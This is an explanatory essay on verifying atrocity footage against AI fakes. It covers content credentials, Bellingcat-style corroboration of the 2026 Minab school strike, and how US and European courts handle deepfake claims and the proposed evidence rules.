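A valid credential does not prove that an event happened, as C2PA itself points out. If soldiers act out the capture of a village in front of a signing camera, the video will have a valid credential. The same could happen if someone uses the camera to film an AI-generated video playing on a good screen. Credentials still make forgery harder, because the forger has to stage a scene, film a screen or find a way to misuse a signing key, rather than just type a sentence into a generator.

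Few witnesses in poor countries can afford a device like the Nikon Z6 III or the Pixel 10 Pro. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of content credentials, but this figure does not measure how many people in war zones have phones that sign their videos. Social media platforms may also remove the manifest.

A detailed credential could endanger the woman at the window, because it may contain the coordinates of her home and the minute she was filming. C2PA's core standard does not require her name, but soldiers could find her without it. A human rights group can redact the location by adding a new manifest, which records that information was removed, but the standard does not allow the group to redact the list of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the video. If a court might need the location later, the group has to store the original securely.

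Durable credentials could undo this protection. If the full manifest is in a searchable repository, anyone with the public copy might be able to find the manifest through the watermark or fingerprint, even if the platform has stripped the woman's data from that copy, as she might expect. An app should therefore ask her before it uploads a manifest anywhere. Quick accepts that fully documenting a file's provenance is sometimes incompatible with a witness's safety.

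### Clips without a credential

Dashti argues that a missing credential is usually neutral, especially for material that is old, reposted or from a conflict zone. A calculation supports this. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake. If 2% of the real clips have a credential and none of the fakes do, 981 clips have no credential, and 50 of those are fake. A missing credential then raises the chance that a clip is fake from 5% to only 5.1%.

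If 90% of the real clips had credentials, only 145 clips would lack one, and 34% of those would be fake. A missing credential therefore matters only when real items from the same source normally have one. If a news agency's cameras sign every photograph, an unsigned picture said to come straight from one of them should be questioned. There is no reason to expect a credential on footage from ordinary phones in Sudan. One of the ICC judges likewise told McDermott and colleagues that judges should adapt their expectations to each conflict.

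Using the Al-Werfalli warrant as an example, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva argue that as convincing fakes become cheaper to make, courts should require stronger corroboration before admitting footage. They consider a verifiable chain of provenance the most efficient way to provide it.

The first part of this argument is reasonable. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

$$\text{odds that a clip is real, given the evidence} = \Lambda \times \text{odds beforehand}$$

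where $\Lambda$, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the clip is real than if it is fake. If 5% of similar clips are fake, the odds beforehand are 19 to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 10 raises them to 190 to 1. If half are fake, the same evidence gives odds of only 10 to 1. A court that wanted the earlier level of confidence would need evidence 19 times as strong.

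A second phone's video, a satellite image or a credible witness can raise the odds that a file is genuine just as well as a signature can. In the Al-Werfalli case, the judges had expert analysis and a witness to support the eighth video.

The procedure the two researchers propose for national courts has a more basic problem. It combines three scores between 0 and 1: $s_1$ for content credentials, $s_2$ for a watermark and $s_3$ for an attestation, a mathematical proof that a particular AI model made the item. With the weights they chose, the calculation is

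$$L = 1-(1-0.6\,s_1)(1-0.3\,s_2)(1-0.1\,s_3), \qquad \Lambda = \frac{L}{1-L}$$

and the court rejects any item with a $\Lambda$ below 10. But an item with three perfect scores has an $L$ of 0.748 and a $\Lambda$ of about 3, so a court that followed the procedure would reject everything. A genuine phone video with a perfect credential would reach only 1.5, because the other two scores are for AI-generated items.

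A strict demand for provenance would also favour the powerful. An army can buy cameras that sign their recordings and film its own version of events, while the people it attacks use whatever phones they have. Someone who filmed a killing in 2019 without such a camera cannot now add a signature from the moment of capture.

Quick's proposal avoids much of this unfairness. Better-documented items would carry more weight, but a phone recording without metadata would remain admissible, and investigators would explain why they could not document it fully. Dashti suggests that a party should preserve and disclose any existing credentials, watermarks or labels, without having to create new ones. Judges can still exclude a clip if they know too little about it. Bienfait notes that in *Ntaganda* the ICC refused to admit a video because the prosecution could not provide the date and time of filming.

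### Keeping signatures valid for decades

Years or decades may pass before a suspect is arrested, and digital signatures do not last that long without extra measures, partly because their certificates expire. If a file has a trusted time-stamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid at the stamped time, so the signature remains acceptable after the certificate expires. Without a time-stamp, the validator checks the certificate against the current date and rejects the file once the certificate has expired.

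Golaszewski and colleagues describe a signed image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. An expert could explain this to a judge, but a defence lawyer could still use a failed validation to challenge the prosecution's video.

A phone cannot get a time-stamp during an internet shutdown. C2PA allows another program to add one later, once a connection is available. This time-stamp proves that the file existed by the later date, which could be long after the killing.

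The algorithms behind signatures can also fail. Quick recalls that the makers of the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, forged digital signatures by exploiting weaknesses in MD5, a hash function once in common use. The usual protection is to renew the record before its algorithm fails. Suppose an archive has a clip signed and time-stamped in 2026, and in 2035 experts warn that the algorithms used are weakening. The archive can get a new time-stamp, made with stronger algorithms, that covers the clip, the old signature and the old time-stamp together. An expert in 2050 can then verify that all three existed in 2035, when nobody could yet forge the old signature or time-stamp. If the archive waits until forgery is possible, a new time-stamp cannot rule out that they were forged before it was made.

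C2PA plans to support ML-DSA, a type of signature designed to resist quantum computers, once common software libraries include it. Archives can already list which algorithms protect each file, so that they can renew the records quickly if an algorithm turns out to be weak.

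## Authenticating footage by corroboration

Most war footage has no credential, and its known history often begins with a stranger's post. Investigators can still test it by corroboration, which means checking it against sources that do not depend on the video itself. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used this method to investigate the missile strikes of 28 February 2026 on the Minab school and the adjacent naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Iran's foreign ministry, which had released two of the videos, had an obvious interest in how the strikes looked. So did US President Donald Trump, who blamed Iran for hitting the school. He also suggested that images of the destruction were AI-generated, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*.

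### Finding the place

Investigators usually begin by looking for the earliest copy of the footage. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) used screenshots from several points in a video of the damaged school to run reverse image searches, which look for matching pictures online. The searches found no copy older than 28 February. This makes it unlikely that the video came from an earlier war, although search engines miss private groups and deleted posts.

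Geolocation means working out where a camera was by matching its pictures to maps and satellite images. A source had told the journalist that the school was on Resalat Boulevard. After about half an hour with Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, the journalist had matched some large trees and the outline of the building. The method also exposes false captions. Some supporters of Iran's former monarchy claimed that a failed Iranian missile had hit the school, and shared a picture of the supposed launch. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab, and came from a town about 800 miles away.

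Bellingcat had a harder task with the ministry's first video, because the camera was just over 2.5 kilometres from the base. Bellingcat used sightlines to work out where the camera was. An analyst finds two objects that line up in the picture, such as a water tower directly in front of a roof, and draws a line through both on a satellite image. The camera must have been somewhere on that line, and a second pair of objects gives another line that crosses the first at the camera's position. Bellingcat concluded that the person filming was most likely at an electrical substation to the south-east.

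The video shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. The fourth hit the area around the school, but another damaged building stood about 100 metres away, and Bellingcat could not tell which building the missile struck.

### Finding the time

Chronolocation means working out when someone recorded a video, often from shadows. In Minab in late February, the sun is due south shortly before noon. Shadows therefore point a little west of north at 11:00 and north-east at 14:00. An analyst who knows where the camera was can measure a shadow's direction and compare it with SunCalc, a program that simulates the sun's position for any place and date. The length of a shadow gives a second estimate. On flat ground,

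$$\tan(\text{height of the sun in degrees}) = \frac{\text{height of the object}}{\text{length of its shadow}}$$

so a 10-metre pole in Minab would have cast a shadow of about 7.7 metres at 11:00 that day and 10.5 metres at 14:00.

Shadows are poor evidence of the date, because the sun takes almost the same path across the sky in mid-October as in late February. On an overcast day there may be no shadows to measure, so an analyst would compare the clouds, wet ground or drifting smoke with weather records.

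Bellingcat used the direction of shadows to date the ministry's first video and a shorter one that an Iranian news agency released in early March. Other evidence of the time came from a satellite image that Al Jazeera (2026) examined and from a statement by the provincial governor, cited in Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

| Evidence | Local time on 28 February |
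|---|---|
| Satellite image of the school, still intact | 10:23 |
| Governor's time for the strike on the school | 10:45 |
| Shadows in the ministry's first video | 10:30 to 11:30 |
| First reports on social media, according to the *New York Times* | Just after 11:30 |
| Shadows in the news agency's video | 13:30 to 14:30 |

Shadows in a Telegram video of the smouldering school matched the earlier period, so Bellingcat concluded that the first wave of strikes had hit the school and that a second wave came at least an hour later. The gap could matter to a court because Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture found that the second bombing hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still there.

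### Other cameras, satellites and witnesses

The ministry's second video shows three Tomahawk missiles just before impact. Bellingcat joined its frames into a rough panorama and matched the buildings to satellite images. One of the impacts also appears in the news agency's video, filmed from a different position. Satellite images taken after the strikes helped confirm that the missiles had hit a clinic and two other buildings on the base. An analyst can also check the sound in footage like this, since the noise of an explosion 2.5 kilometres away should reach the camera about seven seconds after the flash.

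Somebody had edited the second video. It pauses and adds labels when each missile appears, and a few frames are out of order. Bellingcat asked the ministry for a longer version but got no reply. A court would want the unedited file, but the edits do not affect the satellite images that support the video.

In *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026), Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research, described how his team checked the news agency's video. They first matched trees, walls, power poles and cables and studied the shadows. Only then did they look for signs of AI, and they found none.

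An interview with the person who filmed can add information missing from the footage, such as what happened before the recording started. An investigator can ask for the original file and other pictures from the same phone, and check whether the person correctly describes things outside the frame. Bellingcat did not identify anyone who filmed at Minab. Amnesty International spoke to a resident, whose name it withheld for his safety, and Sky News says its journalist Dominic Waghorn travelled to the town to meet survivors. Amnesty also accuses the Iranian authorities of exploiting bereaved families and surviving children for propaganda, so an interviewer would need to know who arranged a meeting and who else was in the room.

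### Three checks or one

Suppose an analyst thinks a clip is as likely to be genuine as fake, so the odds are 1 to 1. The analyst then finds three pieces of support, each ten times likelier if the clip is genuine than if it is fake. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

$$1 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$$

The odds that the clip is genuine are now 1,000 to 1, or about 99.9%.

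But suppose the three are a news report, a human rights group's statement and a neighbour's account, and all of them trace back to the same Telegram post. Once that post existed, the other two would have repeated it whether the clip was genuine or not. They add nothing, and the sum is

$$1 \times 10 \times 1 \times 1 = 10$$

At odds of 10 to 1, the chance that the clip is fake is 1 in 11 instead of about 1 in 1,000. Many real cases fall between these two. If the neighbour had read the post but had also heard the shots, her account might have a ratio of 3, which would raise the odds to 30 to 1.

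An analyst should not treat the three Iranian videos of the Minab strikes as fully independent, because two came from the foreign ministry and the third from a semi-official news agency. The satellite images are better support because Iran did not control them. The *New York Times* and Reuters also reported the US military's preliminary finding that an American strike had probably hit the school. That finding is better support than the videos too, because the US military had no reason to help Iran's case.

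New Lines Magazine reports that three people independently traced the video of the damaged school to the same coordinates. The journalist had seen someone else's answer on Telegram before finishing, so the three were not completely independent, but their agreement still makes a mistake about the place unlikely. However, all three studied the same video, so their agreement is very little evidence about whether anyone had altered the footage, as someone did with the Russian flag videos.

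### Generated second angles

Footage from a second camera used to be especially strong evidence that a video was real, because a forger had to fake the same event twice without contradictions. AI makes this easier. A forger could generate a clip of a shooting, have a model redraw the scene from across the street, and post the result from another account. The clips would match in the soldiers, the smoke and the order of the shots because one was made from the other. An analyst who thought they were independent would multiply the odds that the footage is real by 10, when the correct factor is close to 1. Someone could also fake a second angle of a genuine clip, hoping that people who spotted the fake would reject both.

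No atrocity investigation seems to have published a case in which a forger used one clip to generate a second view of the same event. An analyst can guard against this by looking for details that the first clip could not have supplied. For example, a second camera across the street should show the building behind the first camera, and the analyst can compare that building with older photographs. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) notes that AI videos of the Iran war typically lacked the details of a specific place, unless they showed a well-known landmark. This protection will probably weaken, because a forger can give a model photographs of the street to copy.

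A check on when the clips were posted is harder to defeat. If the second clip was online before the first became public, a stranger could not have made it from the first. Investigators can also ask for both original files and interview the two people separately.

### Less footage and higher costs

Corroboration can fail even when every video is real. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* (2026) describes the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023. Several news organisations and independent groups analysed bystanders' footage, and some contradicted each other or had to correct mistakes they had published. The videos showed the fire and the victims but not who was responsible.

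*When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises interviews with journalists and other investigators about how their work has changed. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said that far less public footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Later that year, Google added a feature to Google Earth that could generate fake satellite views, but soon withdrew it after criticism. With fewer independent images, an investigator may have only one good way to check a clip, where there might once have been three.

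Manisha Ganguly of the *Guardian* said that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone, but may now need expensive software. Emily Tripp, who runs the conflict research group Airwars, thinks the field may need a different mix of skills and people. These are the impressions of a few experienced people, not measurements, but they are consistent with each other.

Some investigators have changed their routines in response. Henk van Ess, a verification expert, warned about pictures that are authentic except for one detail, such as a badge on a uniform. He thinks investigators who rely only on detectors or only on traditional detective work will probably fail. Malachy Browne of the *New York Times* plots every item on a map and a timeline, and his team shows its methods to the public. He says in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual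 investigations* that this openness prompts people with more information to come forward. He expects audio to become extremely difficult to verify. He advises newcomers to have experienced colleagues check their work, since he has seen people in major newsrooms reach wrong conclusions.

### Whose expertise counts

Most of these investigators work far from the places they study. Hamilton, an American law professor, and Okeowo, who works for WITNESS, argue in *Digital Evidence* (2025) that this is a problem. In their account, people such as Syrian activists began filming atrocities partly because outsiders could not get in. Professionals then developed standards to satisfy international courts, and the power to decide what was credible moved to well-funded institutions in richer countries. Hamilton and Okeowo fear that expensive tools for exposing AI fakes will have the same effect, leaving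 the people who filmed unable to defend their own evidence.

One example is the Rohingya Genocide Archive, for which WITNESS trained members of Myanmar's persecuted Rohingya minority to catalogue videos of the army's attacks. These archivists knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were different places, though an outsider could easily have taken the names for two spellings of one. The army had bulldozed or burned some villages, and Google Maps used the government's names instead of the Rohingya ones, so even archivists born in those villages had trouble finding them on a digital map. People who remembered where the villages had been went there and sent back the coordinates.

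The other example is from Nigeria, where security forces fired on protesters at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos on 20 October 2020. Catherine Obianuju, known as DJ Switch, streamed the shooting live on Instagram. The government denied that anyone had died, and the information minister accused her of spreading fake news. Four weeks later CNN published an investigation that supported the protesters' videos, and many activists felt vindicated. Hamilton and Okeowo object that the activists had to depend on a foreign broadcaster for this.

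They want experts to ask each community what it needs, which they say is usually a basic skill such as reverse image searching. Some communities told them that elaborate AI-generated reconstructions would only make people more suspicious.

The Rohingya example is more convincing than the Nigerian one because local knowledge prevented specific errors. Better skills might not have changed much in Nigeria, since the minister still spoke of a "phantom massacre" a year after CNN's report. Both examples come from work that WITNESS supported.

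A defence lawyer could answer that an accused person must be able to test the evidence. A witness who says "I grew up there and I recognise the village" may be right, but another expert cannot repeat the identification. Hamilton and Okeowo accept that communities will sometimes need methods that would convince a court in The Hague, but they do not want courts to set the only standard of truth.

For evidence that might reach a trial, the two aims are compatible more often than this dispute suggests. A former villager can supply the coordinates, and a defence expert can compare them with satellite images from before the army destroyed the village. This works only if the archive records how it got the coordinates, as the Berkeley Protocol would require. The defence may also want to question the villager, which is a harder problem because the villager may be in danger if the army learns who helped.

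### Lists of the dead

Victim records can also support footage. A list that gives the name, age and place of death of a boy shot on a certain street supports a video that appears to show his killing. Airwars (2026) used dozens of sources to name at least 157 people killed at Minab, and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). These names are better evidence of the number of deaths than the photograph of the graves.

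*The Crimson Winter* (2026), a record of about 1,350 pages by the US-based human rights news agency HRANA, covers the first fifty days of the Iranian protests that began in December 2025. It draws on more than 143,330 of HRANA's own reports. HRANA confirmed 7,007 deaths, including 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children and 207 members of the military and government forces, and had another 11,744 cases under review.

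Iran Human Rights, a separate group, normally requires at least two independent sources. In January it stopped publishing daily figures because it could not meet this standard during the internet blackout, according to its *Documented Figures Far Below Reality of Protester Killings* (2026). In September it published a list of more than 4,200 people killed, according to Gooya News' *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026). Of those whose date of death it could establish, 91% died on 8 or 9 January. Both groups present their totals as minimums.

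The New Arab reports that the Iranian government acknowledged 3,117 deaths and published 2,986 names. Iran Human Rights compared the official list with other government sources and found at least 47 people missing from it. Local governors' offices had listed 27 of them, and state media had named the other 20.

These lists, too, can corroborate a video only if they are independent of it. If a researcher added the boy's name after seeing the video, the list does not support it. HRANA gives sources with its published entries, which helps investigators check this. But it withholds names when publication could endanger relatives or witnesses, and keeps those records in secure storage. To use one of those records, a prosecutor would have to find a way for the defence to test it without exposing the family.

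## The deepfake defence in national courts

A lawyer who cannot explain away a damaging video can use the deepfake defence, arguing that AI may have made or altered the video and that the court should exclude or discount it. This defence reached national courts, mostly in the United States, before international ones. Jenkins and colleagues describe the few early attempts as unsuccessful.

### Three early cases

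In early 2022 Guy Reffitt, a member of a Texas militia, became the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested that some of the images might be deepfakes, but called no expert to support this and no other witnesses. Besides footage of the riot, the prosecutors had a recording that Reffitt's son had secretly made of him talking about the riot at home. The son and a militia member who had travelled to Washington with Reffitt also testified against him. The jury convicted him on all five counts.

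The Tesla case was a civil suit brought by the family of Walter Huang, who died in California in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The family wanted to question Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, about recorded statements on the system's safety, including an interview at a 2016 conference. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details, and that public figures like him are often the subject of deepfakes. They offered no evidence that anyone had faked the interview, which Musk had given in front of an audience. Judge Evette Pennypacker found the argument "deeply troubling", because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then disown it. She tentatively ruled that Musk should answer questions under oath for up to three hours. Tesla settled with the family in 2024, just before the trial.

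In the third case, the authorities mistook a real video for a fake. In March 2021, prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes to harass girls in her daughter's cheerleading squad. Their main example was a video of a girl vaping, which a police officer had judged fake just by looking at it. Outside specialists saw no sign that AI had made it, and the prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation before trial. A jury later convicted Spone of harassment over anonymous messages. Jenkins and colleagues list her case as an example of the liar's dividend, but it differs from the other two because the mistake hurt the accused. A war crimes suspect could suffer in the same way if investigators wrongly rejected a video that helped clear him.

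### A fabricated witness and an enhanced shooting

The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the California housing case, had no lawyer and submitted a video of a supposed witness as Exhibit 6C. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and twitches that repeated, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. She dismissed the case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider when the plaintiffs argued that she had suspected AI without proving it.

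Kolakowski caught the fake because it was crude. In the experiments described earlier, people who judged recent AI videos by eye did little better than guessing. With a better fake, a judge would have to ask who filmed the witness and when, or order the witness to appear in person.

In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington State, the accused offered the disputed video. Joshua Puloka had shot several people outside a bar in 2021, killing three, and said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a video editor with no forensic training had sharpened with an AI program. A forensic analyst for the prosecution found that the new version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and said the program had added detail the phone never recorded.

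Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version in March 2024. Washington courts accept a new scientific technique only if specialists in the field generally accept it, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accept AI enhancement. He also expected the enhanced video to confuse the jury and muddle the eyewitness testimony. The defence could still use the original. The ruling does not bind other courts, and specialists may later accept some form of AI enhancement. But it deals with the same danger as the Minneapolis image that falsely showed Alex Pretti with a gun, and a judge in a war crimes trial could follow the same reasoning.

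### Why the American test is easy to meet

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a video must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the video is genuine, and the jury makes the final decision. Testimony from one witness who recognises the scene is usually enough to meet the judge's standard.

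Suppose a judge thinks there is only a 40% chance that the clip of the kneeling man is genuine. If reasonable jurors could believe the neighbour who says it shows her street, the clip still passes the test. The defence can then challenge it in front of the jury.

Many states have similar rules. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court applied Iowa's version in *State v. Amyda* on 9 October 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish its digital history. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court upheld the conviction, ruling that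 the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

Atrocity footage also often comes from an unknown device and has no known digital history. Under the Iowa court's approach, testimony from a survivor who recognises the place and the people could be enough to get a video admitted.

Canadian judges have taken a similar approach. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The Canadian Judicial Council has since published non-binding guidance that advises judges neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration (summarised in Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

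### A proposed rule for alleged deepfakes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules, has prepared a possible Rule 901(c) for disputes about generative AI. Under the draft, the party that calls an item fake must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI had fabricated all or part of it. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial.

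Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and the computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman have proposed a different second step, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025).

| Rule | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a), in force | Nothing | A reasonable jury could find the item authentic |
| Draft 901(c) | A reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated some or all of it | The item is more likely than not authentic |
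| Grimm and Grossman | A jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated some or all of it | Its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger |

In the earlier example, the judge who thought the clip was 40% likely to be genuine would have to exclude it under draft 901(c) if the defence had completed the first step. The neighbour's testimony would not usually be enough on its own because, as the committee explains, a person who knows the scene may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. Under Grimm and Grossman's version, the judge would not have to decide whether the clip was authentic. She could admit a doubtful item that was very important to the case, or exclude one that added little but would turn the jury against the accused.

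Much depends on how easily a challenger can complete the first step. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested listing facts that could help. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, gives the list:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent time-stamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the chain of custody that would have allowed tampering
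- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- known use of generative AI by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts it

A typical war video from social media, including the woman's genuine clip, has at least three of these features: missing metadata, compression artefacts and no original file. If judges treated these common flaws as evidence of fabrication, the defence could shift the burden in almost every case built on bystanders' footage. The prosecutor would then need the kind of corroboration that Bellingcat assembled for Minab. American courts rarely try war crimes, but a court elsewhere that borrowed the draft would have to decide whether damage that platforms routinely cause should count as evidence of fabrication.

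The first step could also be too hard for an innocent person to meet. The person indicted in *Hernandez* because of an informant's false recordings could have sworn that they were false, but might have had no independent evidence or money for an expert. The draft does not settle whether a sworn denial alone would be enough.

### Fifteen judges and a delay

The committee decided in May 2026 that 901(c) was not needed yet, because few courts had dealt with alleged deepfakes. It relied partly on a January survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Brinsa reports that 931 judges (45%) responded. Only fifteen of them, fewer than 2%, had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it once. According to Esquire Solutions, the answers also suggest that an unsupported deepfake objection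 would fail in most federal courtrooms.

The survey could count only the fakes that somebody challenged. The committee learned of the *Hernandez* case because one judge mentioned it in a survey answer. The prosecution had dropped the charges without explaining why in the court record, and no judge had ruled on whether the recordings were authentic. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family and housing disputes.

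The committee discussed the subject again in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told it that she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from real media. Both work on content credentials, which gives them some professional reason to favour provenance over detection. However, the test results described earlier support much of what they said.

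The draft was still unapproved after that meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. The advisory committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. The advisory committee had always intended to keep a finished text ready in case deepfake disputes became common, so a shelved rule could still be adopted later.

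### When a party admits that AI made the evidence

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as the product of AI. Suppose a police officer runs a face recognition program on a video and it identifies a suspect. An expert who relied on that result would have to defend its reliability under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. But if the officer reports the result without knowing how the program works, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

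Rule 707 would close this gap. The party offering the result would have to show that it helps the jury, is based on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the facts of the case. The other side would not have to show anything first, as it would under 901(c). The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In its notes, the committee tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances and whether the other side can examine it. A lawyer offering a detector's score without an expert would probably face the same questions, and detectors' results on compressed war footage would make them hard to answer.

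The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 responses, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Some commenters thought there was not yet a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union said that people were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before publishing the revision for comment. In late 2026, Rule 707 was therefore no closer to taking effect than 901(c).

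### Who should guard against false claims

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, has proposed that the judge alone should decide whether disputed audiovisual evidence is authentic and then instruct the jury to accept that decision. This goes further than the committee's draft, which would let the losing side argue the point again before the jury. Under Delfino's plan, Reffitt's lawyer could not have invited the jurors to doubt footage that the judge had found genuine. Delfino has also written about the limits of the ethics rules meant to stop lawyers from lying about evidence. The Tesla case suggests one such limit, since a lawyer who says only that a video might be fake has not clearly lied. Delfino sent a proposal to the committee in March 2025, according to U.S. Courts records.

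Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, argued in a 2020 article that courts already have the tools they need to handle deepfakes. She still held that view in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). Courts have long dealt with manipulated pictures, and Jenkins and colleagues date the first reported trial over one to 1869. Lawyers also have a professional duty not to offer evidence they know is false or make arguments without a basis. A stricter rule would raise costs for everyone who relies on a genuine video, including people who cannot afford an expert.

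Two American rulings that the committee cites support Pfefferkorn. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned the judgment in the defendant's favour after a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Aceris Law's *Deepfakes in International Arbitration* (2026) also warns that if tribunals demanded expert checks whenever someone alleged the use of AI, parties could make the allegation to cause delay.

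Existing rules worked well for the disputed videos described above, but these were mostly easy cases. The people who called real recordings fake offered little or no support for the claim, and the fake witness in *Mendones* looked wrong. A convincing fake from a trusted source is harder to deal with, as *Hernandez* shows. Lawyers' professional duties would not have helped much in either case, because the liar in *Hernandez* was an informant and the plaintiffs in *Mendones* represented themselves. Heaton and colleagues know of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence, but lawyers account for more than 200 instances of false AI-generated citations and quotations, so they don't always check AI output.

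Evidence law assumes that somebody in the courtroom can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least knows when they can't. Three scholars at Florida State University question this assumption for judges as well as juries, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). If they are right, Delfino's plan to move the decision from the jury to the judge will help only if the judge relies more on provenance and corroboration than on how the video looks. A judge can at least hear experts at length before the trial and, unlike jurors, give reasons that an appeal court can review. Jurors may also be influenced by their feelings about who supplied the video. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Hany Farid said that a false claim of tampering with police body-camera footage could gain acceptance in places where people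 distrust the police.

The first step of draft 901(c) mostly codifies what judges already do, as *Amyda* and the survey suggest. The main change would be the second step, which would require stronger proof from the party offering an item once there was a concrete reason to doubt it. That seems fair for a video at the centre of a case, provided judges do not treat a missing original as a reason for doubt when the platform or the war explains why it is missing.

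### Trials of international crimes in Europe

European courts have convicted people of war crimes with the help of digital evidence, often under universal jurisdiction. Many of these courts have no separate test of authenticity like Rule 901. Judges hear the evidence, decide how much weight it deserves, and usually give written reasons.

A defendant may dispute the legal meaning of a video without disputing that it is real. In 2017 a Stockholm court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, to life in prison for taking part in the shooting of seven captured soldiers in 2012. A video showed the killings, and Sakhanh did not claim it was fake. He argued that a rebel court had lawfully sentenced the soldiers to death, but the judges rejected this defence.

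Swedish courts can get a technical opinion from a state laboratory. Bienfait reports that in the *Saeed* case in Örebro, the National Forensic Centre examined images posted on Facebook and concluded that they had not been manipulated. Dutch prosecutors must prove that digital material is authentic and supply a police officer's signed statement on how investigators collected and preserved it. Neither procedure requires the accused to raise a doubt first, so either might expose a fake that a poorly funded defence team missed.

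Two convictions in 2025 show different uses of such evidence. On 16 June a Frankfurt court convicted Alaa M., a Syrian doctor, of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in medical and military facilities. The evidence of torture included the "Caesar" photographs of dead detainees, which a Syrian military photographer had smuggled out of the country. The judges also needed evidence of what Alaa M. himself had done. On 28 May a Paris court convicted Majdi N., a former spokesman for the armed group Jaysh al-Islam, of complicity in conscripting minors, among other crimes. A lawyer for the civil parties (victims who take part in a French criminal trial) confronted him with a July 2015 video of children making weapons for the group and asked what he had known.

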